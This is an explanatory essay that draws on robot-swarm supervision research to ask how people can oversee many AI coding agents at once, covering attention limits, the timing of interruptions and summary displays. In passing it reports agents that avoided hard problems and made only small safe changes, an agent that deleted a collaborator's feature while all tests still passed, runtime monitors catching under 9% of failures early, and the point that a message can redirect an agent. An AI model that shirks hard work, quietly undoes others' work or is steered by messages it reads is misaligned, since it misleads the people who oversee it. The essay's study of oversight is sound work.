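# What research on supervising robot swarms can teach people who oversee large numbers of AI software agents

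## Robot swarms and populations of software agents compared

A software agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code repository. One person can now run several agents at once, and a few people run hundreds. That person is responsible for what the agents do but cannot read everything they write. Since the early 2010s, researchers who work with robot swarms have studied the similar problem of how one operator can follow and direct more machines than anyone can watch individually. Their field, human-swarm interaction, has results on group displays, the timing of commands, finding a faulty machine and how many machines one person can manage. How far those results apply to software agents depends on how alike the two kinds of group are.

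Even one agent writes much faster than a person can read. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) found that, across about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with about 5 for an adult reading silently. While writing, one agent is therefore six to nine times as fast as its reader, and three agents together are about twenty times as fast or more. Agents sometimes pause, for instance while tests run, which narrows the gap somewhat, but the reading speed is for ordinary prose, and judging code takes longer.

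Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give this volume as one reason why having a human overseer does not guarantee oversight. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that a supervisor may manage to follow one agent in detail but not hundreds, so the problem "becomes one of attention allocation". The supervisor has to decide which agents to look at and which behaviour to interrupt.

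### What a swarm operator does

A robot swarm consists of many simple robots whose group behaviour arises from local rules and interactions with neighbours, with no central plan. In flocking, the usual example, each robot keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and stays near their centre. A flock forms even though no robot holds a description of it. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, the first survey of the field, name two main advantages of this design: the group keeps working when single robots fail, and it can grow to large numbers. They also note that most swarms at the time existed only in laboratories and simulations, so swarm results may not reflect experience in the field.

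Although a swarm runs itself, Kolling and colleagues give three reasons for it to have a human operator. A person can notice and correct failings of the automatic behaviour, supply information that the robots lack, and change the goal when the mission changes. However, operators do not always improve performance. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling summarises an experiment in which 32 participants directed a simulated swarm that collected information from scattered targets. In open space, a simple autonomous swarm scored better than the human operators. The operators were useful on maps full of obstacles, where the built-in behaviours lost their performance guarantees and people adapted.

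The operator rarely tells individual robots what to do. Kolling and colleagues sort the controls into four types: switching the whole swarm to another behaviour, changing a parameter such as the distance between robots, altering the environment (with virtual beacons, for example), and steering a few leaders whose movement influences the rest. More recent interfaces follow this pattern. The survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes interfaces that let a person use gestures and sketches to specify the spatial result the swarm should produce.

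### How people come to run many software agents

Foster distinguishes agents from ordinary programs by saying that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A program follows steps fixed in advance, while an agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it runs, using its observations, memory and tools. By this definition, a robot that follows a preset path is not an agent, and presumably neither is a swarm robot that applies three fixed rules for flocking. Individual swarm robots are therefore very different from individual software agents.

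Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran coding agents in parallel. The developers usually started another agent to avoid sitting idle while the first one worked. Running three at once was most common, and the paper's example of a normal load is one agent on a user interface feature, one on a bug in the server code and one writing tests. One developer had spread small, isolated problems over 20 sessions. The participants were early adopters, half of them doctoral interns, so these numbers do not represent the average programmer.

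Software can also start the agents itself. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's guide *Run agents in parallel*, a session can hand side tasks to subagents that return a summary, and a lead session can assign work to a team. A script can run many subagents and check their results against each other, and a single command can split one large change among 5 to 30 agents. In these cases, the person chose the goal but did not choose what each agent is doing, and may not know. The term *agent population* covers all these cases and means many software agents running at the same time under one person or team, whether or not they cooperate.

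### Control complexity

Kolling and colleagues borrow the notation computer scientists use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of its input. They apply it to control complexity, which is how the operator's effort grows with the number of machines, *n*.

Suppose the operator draws a region on a map and orders the robots to search it. Drawing the region takes the same effort for ten robots as for a thousand, so the effort is constant, written O(1). This holds only if the robots avoid collisions and handle their other interactions without help.

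Suppose that each robot searches its own district independently and the operator attends to each in turn. Twice as many robots need twice as much attention, so the operator's effort is O(n). Because the robots do not depend on each other, an organisation can handle more of them by adding operators. Fan-out, an estimate of how many machines one person can manage, applies to this case.

The operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots, *n*, when the robots depend on each other and only the operator can coordinate them. This is written O(>n). Kolling and colleagues give the example of robots pushing a box together under human control. If any two robots can get in each other's way, doubling the group from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs to watch from 45 to 190.

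The notation describes how effort grows with the number of machines, not how hard the work is, so constant effort can still be heavy. The difference between the classes hardly matters with three machines, but with a hundred it determines whether the job is possible.

Swarms appeal to designers because they could allow O(1) control, in which the operator's effort does not grow with the number of robots. Kolling and colleagues qualify this because operators in complex missions tend to divide the swarm and give the parts different orders. With *k* groups that do not affect each other, the effort is O(k) at best, and each group behaves like one robot in the independent case. The effort grows faster than *k* if the groups interfere with each other. The number of groups depends on the task and need not rise with the number of robots, so a thousand robots in four groups may still be manageable.

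This is probably the survey's most important point for software agents. The developer with a feature, a bug and a set of tests has three agents and three groups. When every agent has its own task, the number of groups, *k*, equals the number of agents, *n*, and the advantage that made swarms attractive disappears. If the bug fix also changes code that the new feature depends on, the developer's situation is closer to the box-pushing case.

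### Swarms and teams

Kolling and colleagues distinguish swarms from other multi-robot systems. In those other systems, the robots have explicitly represented goals, make individual and group plans, differ in their capabilities and can take different roles. They may cooperate or work entirely apart, as when each searches a different area for victims. A swarm robot on its own would probably accomplish nothing useful, because the important behaviour exists only in the group.

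By nearly all of these criteria, groups of software agents count as teams. A coding agent has a goal stated in words, can write a plan, and can fix a bug with no other agent running. Mitchell and colleagues describe agent systems with planners, executors and evaluators. In Anthropic's agent teams, a lead session assigns the tasks and combines the results.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, first ran its agents without roles, in an arrangement closer to a swarm. The agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three, mostly because they waited for access to the file. When Cursor removed that bottleneck, the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided them into planners, workers and a judge. The team structure worked, and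 Cursor used it to run hundreds of agents on one project. The evidence is one company's account of its own engineering, and a badly designed shared file does not prove that equal agents can never coordinate.

Calling a group of software agents a "swarm" does not mean that it behaves like one. OpenAI gave the name to a framework in which agents coordinate through prompts, and Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, tested how well the framework supported swarm behavior. They turned the three flocking rules into prompts for three simulated birds. The birds interacted locally and without central control, as a swarm should. However, they flocked less well than birds with hard-coded rules, and the simulation took about 300 times as long, so Rahman and colleagues judged that the system failed on scalability. Faster models will reduce that slowdown, but the models in this test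 were instructed to imitate a swarm, which the agents that people run for work do not try to do.

Kolling, however, conjectures that "large-scale systems look like swarms". This is somewhat plausible from the operator's point of view, because someone overseeing five hundred agents may see only the overall result, however carefully each agent plans. Foster also expects large groups of agents to show behaviour that no single agent intended. But Kolling's conjecture comes from a slide and has no experiment to support it, and it is not relevant to the usual group of three agents.

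The older research on independent robots may therefore fit software agents better than swarm research does. It assumes that an operator can leave a machine alone for some time before its performance falls below an acceptable level, a property called neglect tolerance, and that the operator's job is to return to each machine before then. An agent that stops to ask a question and sits idle until somebody answers fits this description closely. Kolling and colleagues say that neglect tolerance and fan-out apply once a swarm has split into independent groups. Swarm research becomes relevant when many agents share one task, or when their interactions produce results that nobody assigned.

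### Four differences, and a test

Four differences between swarms and agent populations bear on nearly every finding.

Swarm robots usually do the same task in different places. Software agents with the same supervisor may do unrelated tasks, so an average across them can be meaningless.

Unlike robots, software agents in a code repository have no physical position or movement. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists alignment, grouping and coverage as measures that summarise a swarm, and all three depend on position or movement. However, two agents that edit the same file are near each other in a sense that matters.

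A swarm robot may send its neighbours little more than its location, but software agents communicate in language, so one agent can pass another a mistaken conclusion or leave out a fact the other needs. Foster adds that an agent uses the same process to interpret messages and instructions, so a message can redirect the agent that receives it.

Many software agents run on the same model and so share its weaknesses. In all the arrangements that Anthropic's guide describes, for example, the workers are Claude sessions. Swarm robots often run identical programs too, so the contrast is partly one of emphasis. The robustness that swarm researchers value is mainly against the loss of single robots, where one robot's broken motor doesn't harm the others. Cursor is a partial exception among agent populations because it uses different models for different roles.

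Given these differences, a finding about swarms applies to software agents only if the mechanism behind it is also present in them. For example, neglect benevolence is the property that a group does better if the operator waits before giving the next command. It depends on robots still adjusting to one another after the last command, which agents that never interact don't do.

An operator can send any number of robots to search a region with one command because the robots are interchangeable and keep out of each other's way unaided. Claude Code's command for splitting a large change comes close to meeting both conditions for software agents. The pieces belong to a single change, and each agent works in a separate copy of the code, so the agents don't interfere with each other. Giving the order therefore takes about the same effort for 30 agents as for 5. But each agent then submits its own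 proposed change, and the work of reading them all grows in proportion to the number of agents, or O(n). The operator of a search swarm can instead look at how much of the region the robots have covered. The finding therefore applies to commanding software agents, but it extends to checking them only if someone has a way to check the whole batch at once.

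## Waiting before a new command: the 2012 foraging experiment

The idea that a swarm may do better if its operator waits comes from a simulated search task, which swarm researchers call foraging. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people from the Pittsburgh area to steer 40 robots around an open space 100 metres square and find 40 coloured targets. Participants had a worksheet showing roughly how many targets each region held. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, and each robot could see only 4 metres, so a scattered swarm would find very little.

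Each participant did the task three times, on different maps and in random order. One run had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old, so operators saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after sending it. The remaining run had the same delay, but the display also predicted each robot's position from its speed and heading.

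### How a new command brings error back

The operators steered mainly by broadcasting a direction to the whole swarm. Every robot followed it inaccurately because each had its own error in estimating north. These errors had a standard deviation of 68 or 80 degrees, depending on how one reads the paper's notation, so the robots set off in widely different directions just after a command.

Each robot then corrected its heading every two seconds by estimating which way its neighbours were moving and averaging their headings with its own. Random errors largely cancel in an average. If all 40 robots could have seen each other, they would have agreed after one round, and their shared heading would have had about a sixth of a single robot's error (the square root of 40 is about 6.3). But each robot saw only the neighbours within 4 metres, so agreement took several rounds to spread and the final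 direction was usually somewhat off.

A new direction starts the process again, because each robot interprets it with the same faulty sense of north as before. The robots drive at half a metre per second, so two neighbours that are 2 metres apart and drive in opposite directions lose sight of each other after two seconds, about one round of averaging. If commands come too quickly, parts of the swarm can break off, and robots in separate parts can no longer correct each other.

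Operators could also help hold the swarm together by switching on a spacing rule, which pushed robots apart when they were closer than 1.5 metres and drew them together when they were more than 3 metres apart. The extra movement made it harder for robots to judge their neighbours' direction, so operators could give this command too early as well. For this reason, Walker and colleagues left the timing to the operator.

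### Did waiting help?

| Condition | Targets found | Commands issued | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 27.81 | 0.084 |
| Delay of 10 seconds each way | 16.71 | 17.76 | 0.111 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.86 | 18.86 | 0.116 |

These are averages per run. Connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix of the network that links each robot to its neighbours. It is zero when the swarm has split into separate parts, and it rises as the swarm becomes harder to split.

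With a delay, operators sent about a third fewer commands and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as considerable support for neglect benevolence, since the delay made operators wait, which gave the robots time to settle. Cohesion was supposed to help operators find targets, but they found the most with no delay, when they sent the most commands and their swarms were less cohesive.

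The experiment supports waiting only indirectly, because the delay also made operators steer using an outdated view of the swarm, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects. The predictive display comes closest to separating them. With it, participants sent about a third fewer commands than with no delay and found only one fewer target on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that many of the extra commands achieved little, although a sample of 21 people could easily miss a real difference of one target. The connectivity result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper's plots show connectivity at the end of each heading command, and longer commands give the robots more time to regroup before the measurement. A direct test would have made some operators wait when there was no delay.

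The figures above don't show that operators who often issued commands did worse than those who let the swarm adjust, though Kolling and colleagues say so in their survey. The abstract of a companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), describes two strategies that were equally successful, with no difference in the number of targets found. Some operators used the spacing rule often, which kept the swarm together and covered more ground but left it further off the intended heading. Others rarely used it, and their swarms more often agreed on a direction.

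### The best moment to give a command

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. One way to write the definition is to let T(w) be the total time the swarm takes to reach its second goal when the operator waits w before sending the second command. Neglect benevolence means that T(w) is smaller than T(0) for some w greater than zero.

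Nagavalli and colleagues proved that waiting sometimes helps in a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change is a linear function of the current state and the command. They didn't prove that waiting helps in general. They also gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to give a new command.

A one-dimensional example shows how waiting can save time. The centre of a group starts at position 0 on a line and moves towards its goal at a speed equal to the remaining distance. The first goal is 10. The operator then decides that the group should go to 4 instead, and counts it as arrived once its centre is within 0.1 of that point.

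If the operator sends the new command at once, the group starts with a speed of 4 and slows down as it approaches the new goal. The remaining distance after time t is 4e^(−t), which falls to 0.1 when t = ln 40, or about 3.7. If the operator waits, the group is still heading for 10, so it starts with a speed of 10. Its position is 10(1 − e^(−t)), and it comes within 0.1 of the new goal at about t = 0.5. If the operator sends the new command then, the group stays within 0.1 of that goal.

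| Wait before the new command | Position at that moment | Total time to reach 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

The saving is large but depends on precise timing. Being late by 0.1 loses about half of the benefit, and waiting more than about 0.85 is worse than not waiting. In this example, waiting helps only when the new goal lies between the starting point and the old goal. If the new goal were −4, switching at once would take 3.7 and waiting 0.5 would raise the total to 4.9, because the group would spend the wait moving the wrong way. If it were 20, waiting 0.5 would raise the total from 5.3 to 5.6.

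This example and the foraging experiment both fit the definition, but waiting helps for different reasons. Here, the operator gains by waiting because the old command happens to move the group quickly towards the new goal. In the foraging experiment, waiting gave the robots time to average out their errors, which are absent from this example.

A real swarm has many robots, so a person can hardly judge the best moment for a new command by eye. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) tested whether people could learn to do so. Participants had to redirect a swarm that was already changing from one shape to another, and the researchers compared their timing with the calculated best moment. People learned to come close to it, and they could do better when the display showed the quantities on which the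 robots were converging. An operator's timing therefore depends partly on whether the screen shows how far the group has settled.

An alternative is to let the operator command at any time but make the commands weaker. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) simulated a swarm that chooses a site the way honeybees choose a nest. The operator placed beacons to attract the robots. In one scenario, the best site had traps around it that the operator didn't know about. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons, which attracted only robots already exploring nearby. It lost at least 80% with strong beacons, which also sent out robots waiting at the hub. The simulation didn't vary the timing of commands, but it supports the more general point that a group's own behaviour can be worth protecting from its operator.

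### Reasons to leave a software agent alone

Someone might wait before giving new instructions to software agents for three reasons. The agents may still be settling as a group, a single agent may have unfinished work that a new instruction would spoil, or the interruption may be more trouble for the person than it is worth. Only the first is neglect benevolence as swarm research uses the term, although all three can lead to the same advice.

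Agents that work separately do not need time to settle on a shared plan after a command, but a team might. Suppose a lead agent has just divided a job among ten workers, and the person changes the goal a minute later. Some workers may then follow the new plan while others still follow the old one, so it could be better to wait until the team has a consistent plan before changing the goal. This is a guess, and the experiments described below cannot confirm it because each interrupts a single model or agent. A test would change a team's goal at different times after the work had been divided and measure the total time to finish, which would give the curve T(w) for software agents.

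Waiting also may not work for AI agents as it does for a flock of robots. The robots' averaging cancels errors because the errors are random and independent. Agents that exchange messages have no comparable step, and they may pass a mistake on to one another.

The mechanism in the one-dimensional example applies even less well to software agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to convert ten files, then decides that four are enough. The numbers match the goals of 10 and 4 in that example, but an agent with ten files to convert works no faster than an agent with four. The user therefore gains nothing by waiting for the fourth file, and may as well tell the agent now to stop after four.

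### Changing the instructions partway through

Unfinished work is a more serious reason for waiting. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) stopped models partway through mathematics and programming problems and inserted a correction the models needed to reach the right answer. Performance fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. A common cause was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model doubts the correction and carries on with the original problem.

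Part of that harm came from the form of the message. When Wu and colleagues added a short statement, worded as if the model had written it, that the user had verified the update, the harm disappeared on two easier sets of mathematics problems and shrank on the harder ones. Continuing after a correction also usually took less computation than starting again. The main results come from fairly small open-weight models from 2025, which were reasoning without tools.

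When an instruction changes, an agent can leave traces of the old one in the tools it uses. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave web-browsing agents 165 tasks and interrupted them to add, correct or remove a requirement. In one example, the user changed the starting point while the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university. In a failed run, the agent noted the change but left the old address in the route planner, so its answer was for the wrong journey.

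Zou and colleagues also varied when the interruption came. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47% of the tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 47% to 42%. They conclude that larger models can reuse their earlier work, while smaller ones are more easily misled by it. The evidence for this is weak. Most of the improvement for Opus came between the first two of the four positions tested. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are also identical at three of the four positions, presumably because of a copying error.

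More recent evidence on coding agents points the opposite way for the strongest systems. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) let an agent work for a while, saved its history and files, and then had it continue twice from that point, once undisturbed and once with a relevant change, such as an edit by a collaborator, an altered tool, corrective feedback or a revised goal. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, completed 67% of the undisturbed continuations and 25% of the changed ones.

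An agent gets credit on this test's main score if it succeeds in both continuations or had already finished before the change was due. GPT-6 Astra's score averaged 20 percentage points lower at the last three of the nine positions than at the first three, and Claude Fable 5.1's averaged 15 points lower. A few weaker systems did slightly better with late changes, although their scores had much less room to fall. Huang and colleagues used newer models, a different kind of task and stricter checks than Zou and colleagues, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

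These checks caught failures that a busy supervisor could easily miss. In one case, a collaborator added a feature while the agent was working. The agent used it at first, then deleted it while fixing the original bug. All 39 of the original tests passed, so someone looking only at the test results would have concluded that the agent had coped with the change.

These experiments varied when a change arrived. None of them compared telling an agent about a known change immediately with telling it later, so they don't show that it is better to wait until the agent has finished. If late changes do more harm, as they did for the strongest coding agents, someone who already knows that the goal has changed should probably tell the agent early. Waiting until the end of the task might still be better than interrupting near the end, but testing that would take a separate experiment.

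Huang and colleagues also tested a remedy on five systems. They told the agent that something had changed, let it look at the current state, and removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the main score by 6 to 9 points, though no system scored above 18%. Removing the old conversation contributed the most to the gain in four of the five systems, so it may help to keep the files and give the new instruction to an agent that has not read the old one.

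### The cost to the person

Interrupting an agent takes attention, because the person has to find out what the agent has done, decide what is wrong and write an instruction that fits the current state of the work. Someone overseeing ten agents has to do this while the other nine keep working.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that, as they gain experience, people stop checking every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though the figures don't show whether people interrupted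 at the right moments.

Waiting for a turn to end usually meant only a short delay, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But in early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, and an agent that has misunderstood its task can do a lot of useless work in that time.

The reasons for interrupting matter more here than the rates. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% changed the requirements. Neglect benevolence concerns an operator with a new goal for a group that is responding properly to the old one. Most interruptions of coding agents seem to have other causes, and often the agent lacks something that waiting won't provide.

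Asking a person to approve every action avoids the problem of timing but quickly uses up their attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that the review can become a habit. Claude Code now works without this manual review by default on several plans. The timing of interruptions matters more as a result, because the agent no longer stops for the person at each step.

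### The case for stepping in early

A flock is disordered just after it receives a command, but it becomes more ordered with time. An AI agent that has misread its task doesn't recover this way, and the longer it runs, the more work it usually builds on the mistake. The agent's case is closer to neglect tolerance, where performance declines while nobody attends to the machine.

The decline can begin early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by agents working in a terminal. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7. They were past recovery at around step 12 and showed the first visible sign of failure at around step 16. "Past recovery" needs careful reading in studies of this kind. *Failure as a Process* (2026), for example, calls an error "unrecoverable" if no agent was observed to recover from it.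 That doesn't prove that recovery was impossible or tell us whether a person could have rescued the run.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found a similar pattern in 47 longer runs of 40 to 100 steps. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run, and in four runs the decisive step was among the first five. In seven of the 47 runs, the agent gave no explicit sign of failure after its first edit and usually submitted a patch that did not fix the problem.

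Given these findings, it is risky to wait for visible trouble, because a person who looks only when the agent stops may already be too late. But stepping in early is also hard. In the analysis that Zhao and colleagues cite, monitors that read the run as it happened caught only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before the point of no return. A person watching many agents is unlikely to do much better by glancing at each.

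Supervisors also don't need to step in at every sign of trouble. *Cadence* (2026), which describes a system for guiding coding agents, notes that an agent can often correct a minor error, such as a misused tool, at the next step. When the problem is small, the system gives the agent advice and lets it continue. It discards the agent's next action only when the agent is stuck or about to make things worse.

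Zhao and colleagues trained small models to examine each action before a coding agent carries it out, and to intervene only when there is good reason to think this will help more than waiting for the agent to recover by itself. The models can allow the action, send the agent back to reconsider, or pause and ask a person. Using them raised task completion by up to 14% on one benchmark and up to 10% on another. Deciding when to intervene is difficult even in hindsight. When GPT-5.5 labelled past runs to produce the training data, human auditors rejected about a quarter of the interventions it proposed.

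*PAUSE* (2026) describes a system that gives an agent guidance just before its first edit to the source code, whether or not anything looks wrong, so the system doesn't need to detect errors. By then the agent has read some of the code and has a plan, but it has no half-finished changes that new advice could disrupt. A person could check an agent's plan at the same point.

Waiting to give a new command makes least sense when an agent is about to take an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a hundred agents taking ten actions each would take about eight irreversible ones. The real number depends heavily on the work, and agents that edit separate copies of a code repository may take none.

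A person who is unsure whether to interrupt an agent can often pause it first and decide afterwards. In the foraging experiment, a stopped swarm could not go on settling, because the robots learned their neighbours' headings by watching them move. A software agent need not lose anything when paused. Huang and colleagues saved each agent's history and files and resumed from them twice. But a pause is safe only while nothing else changes the agent's surroundings. If another agent edits the same files in the meantime, the paused agent resumes with out-of-date information. All 17 systems in *SWE-Shift* scored zero on changes that left an agent with out-of-date evidence.

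## Showing a group by its centre and spread: the limited-bandwidth experiment

An operator can time or aim a command well only if the display shows what the swarm is doing. Showing every robot requires a radio link that can carry all their positions and an operator who can take them all in. In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues (2012) tested how much of this information operators need. A companion paper, *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, describes the set-up more fully.

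Twenty-five people steered 30 simulated robots around an open area with six regions, each containing one coloured target. They had to work out which target was in which region. Each run lasted ten minutes, and they had two commands, one that sent the swarm towards a point and one that stopped it. As in the foraging experiment, each robot misjudged the direction at first and then averaged its heading with those of its neighbours.

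Every participant used three displays, in random order. In the first, only one robot at a time could report its position, and it then passed the turn to a random neighbour. The screen showed the last 21 reports, so some robots appeared several times and others not at all.

With the second display, the robots pooled their data and sent a summary. The screen showed an ellipse around their average position, and the ellipse grew as the robots scattered. It also showed how much their headings differed and what percentage of them could sense each target. The third display showed every robot and updated twice a second.

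Operators did poorly with the single reports and well with the other two displays. Kolling and colleagues describe performance with the summary and the full display as statistically indistinguishable. The companion paper reports the same pattern in how well the swarm held together. With only 25 participants, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for the full display. The single reports were slow as well as sparse, so the poor results with them don't show that closely following a few robots would fail.

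Participants who gave more commands had better-connected swarms, although the instructions warned that commands given too soon could break up the swarm. This complicates the advice to wait before giving a new command. These participants tended to choose points close to the swarm's centre, which can draw the robots together. An operator can only do this if the display shows roughly where the centre is, and the ellipse was enough for that.

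### Why a few numbers were enough

A full description of 30 robots takes 90 numbers, since each robot has two coordinates and a heading. The summary takes about a dozen, and would take no more for 300 robots.

Operators lost little by seeing only the summary because the robots were interchangeable and it didn't matter which one was where. The robots also had the same goal and kept averaging their headings, so the average described most of them fairly well. They moved in one space, where a metre is the same for every robot and the average position is a real place.

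The commands also mattered because both went to the whole swarm. Information about individual robots is of little use to an operator who can only command the group. Here, an operator who noticed one robot straying could not have steered only that robot back.

The summary also saved the operator some work by giving a figure for how closely the robots' headings agreed. When the screen showed every robot, participants had to judge this by eye.

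However, a single summary can fail badly when a swarm splits, because an ellipse drawn around two separate groups has its centre in the empty space between them. Nunnally and colleagues reduced this problem by letting up to four robots report every half second, so a group that had broken away could send its own summary.

### Larger swarms and other tasks

Later experiments mostly support the result. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, showed 26 people a swarm of 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds at a time and asked them to draw the outline it would have at the end. The score was the area the drawn and real outlines shared, divided by the area they covered in total. People averaged 51.2% when they saw only the centre and an ellipse, and 50.5% when they saw every robot.

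Walker also tried two displays that showed only a few robots, chosen as leaders. People scored 45.5% with one and 46.9% with the other, so showing a few robots worked somewhat less well than summarising the whole swarm.

In another of Walker's tests, 21 people steered the swarm past obstacles to a goal. They were about as fast with the ellipse as with the full display, but worse at estimating which way the swarm was heading, because the ellipse didn't show direction. A summary can therefore be good enough for one task and not for another. Participants in both tests ranked the full display most helpful, even though it clearly improved only the direction estimates.

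Showing operators more information can also make their work harder. Walker gave some participants in a search task the normal display plus lines between robots that could communicate and a graph of the swarm's size and recent finds. These participants didn't find significantly more targets than the others, and they reported a higher workload and, in the questionnaires, less trust in the swarm. Many called the extra information unnecessary or distracting.

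Having no overview at all is much worse. Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness*, asked people to help 25 simulated robots gather in one place despite walls in the way. Untrained participants who could see the whole arena gathered 90% of the robots. Those who could see only what one robot sensed at a time gathered between 45% and 59%, and with no operator, 42% of the robots gathered. Three experts from the development team reached about 85% without the overview, so practice can make up for much of the loss. Someone who supervises software agents by opening one transcript after another is in a similar position.

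### Finding out what is wrong

People seem to prefer seeing individual robots when they are looking for errors. In *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people two short videos of 50 drones, one with a dot for each drone and one with a heat map, which colours an area by how many drones are in it. Of the 100, 79 preferred the heat map for larger swarms, and 74 preferred the dots for detecting errors. The researchers suggest keeping the heat map as the main display and adding the individual view as a diagnostic tool.

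These are opinions from people who watched videos and had no faulty robot to find, but simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose one of 30 robots breaks down and ends up 10 metres behind the centre of the others. The average position moves by only a third of a metre. If the other 29 have a standard deviation of 3 metres in that direction, the standard deviation for the whole group rises to about 3.5 metres. On the screen, this looks like a slightly looser swarm, because the summary combines the broken robot with the healthy ones. The broken robot's effect on the average becomes smaller as the group grows.

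### What could take the place of position

Software agents meet the conditions for a simple summary when many of them have the same kind of job. Suppose 100 agents each convert one file to a new format. Every agent has the same goal, and "converted" means the same for each file, so "92 converted, 8 failed" describes the batch well.

A developer whose agents are building a feature, fixing a bug and writing tests has no such figure. The developer can also stop or redirect a single agent, which participants in the swarm experiment could not do with a robot, so information about individuals is more useful to the developer than it was to the participants.

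Since software agents have no position to average, a display has to use something else.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | What it can show about a group | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Often the agent's own estimate, or steps ticked off a plan | How much of a batch of similar jobs remains | Whether the finished part is correct |
| Cost | Usage records | Total spending, whatever the tasks | Whether the spending achieved anything |
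| Files touched | Activity records | Where agents may get in each other's way | What the agents changed |
| Kind of task | The assignment, or a model's reading of the transcript | Which agents it makes sense to compare | Whether an agent has drifted from its assignment |
| State, such as working, waiting or finished | Partly from activity records | How many agents need a person | Agents that are busy but getting nowhere |

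Progress is probably the weakest substitute for position, although it looks the most like it. A robot's coordinates come from a measurement with a known error, but an agent that reports being half done may have misjudged the job. Half of a bug fix also has little in common with half of a set of tests. Cost is easier to add up because it is measured in dollars for every task.

### A hundred agents at 50%

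Suppose a display shows 100 agents at an average of 50% progress. They may all be half done, in which case the supervisor can probably leave them alone. Or 50 may have finished while the other 50 are stuck at the start and need help.

The swarm display showed the centre and also the spread, which distinguishes these two cases. The standard deviation is 0 percentage points in the first and 50 in the second. But two other populations can match in both centre and spread and still differ in ways that matter.

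| Progress of the 100 agents | Average | Standard deviation | Finished | Still at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 at 0%, 50 at 100% | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 at 20%, 50 at 80% | 50% | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 at 0%, 64 at 50%, 18 at 100% | 50% | 30 | 18 | 18 |

The last two populations have the same average and standard deviation, but every agent in one is under way, while 18 agents in the other have not started, perhaps because something is blocking them. A bar chart of progress would show the difference at once. Robots in a flock rarely cause this problem because their shared rules keep them close together, so a centre and a spread describe the group fairly well. The same summary can mislead for independent agents because nothing pulls them towards the average.

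Even the full distribution of progress can mislead. If all 100 agents are half done and waiting for the same password, the chart looks the same as if they were all working. A count of agents in each state would show that all 100 are waiting, and the supervisor could unblock them all by supplying the password. The display should also show how long agents have waited, because those idle since the morning are more of a concern than those that stopped a minute ago.

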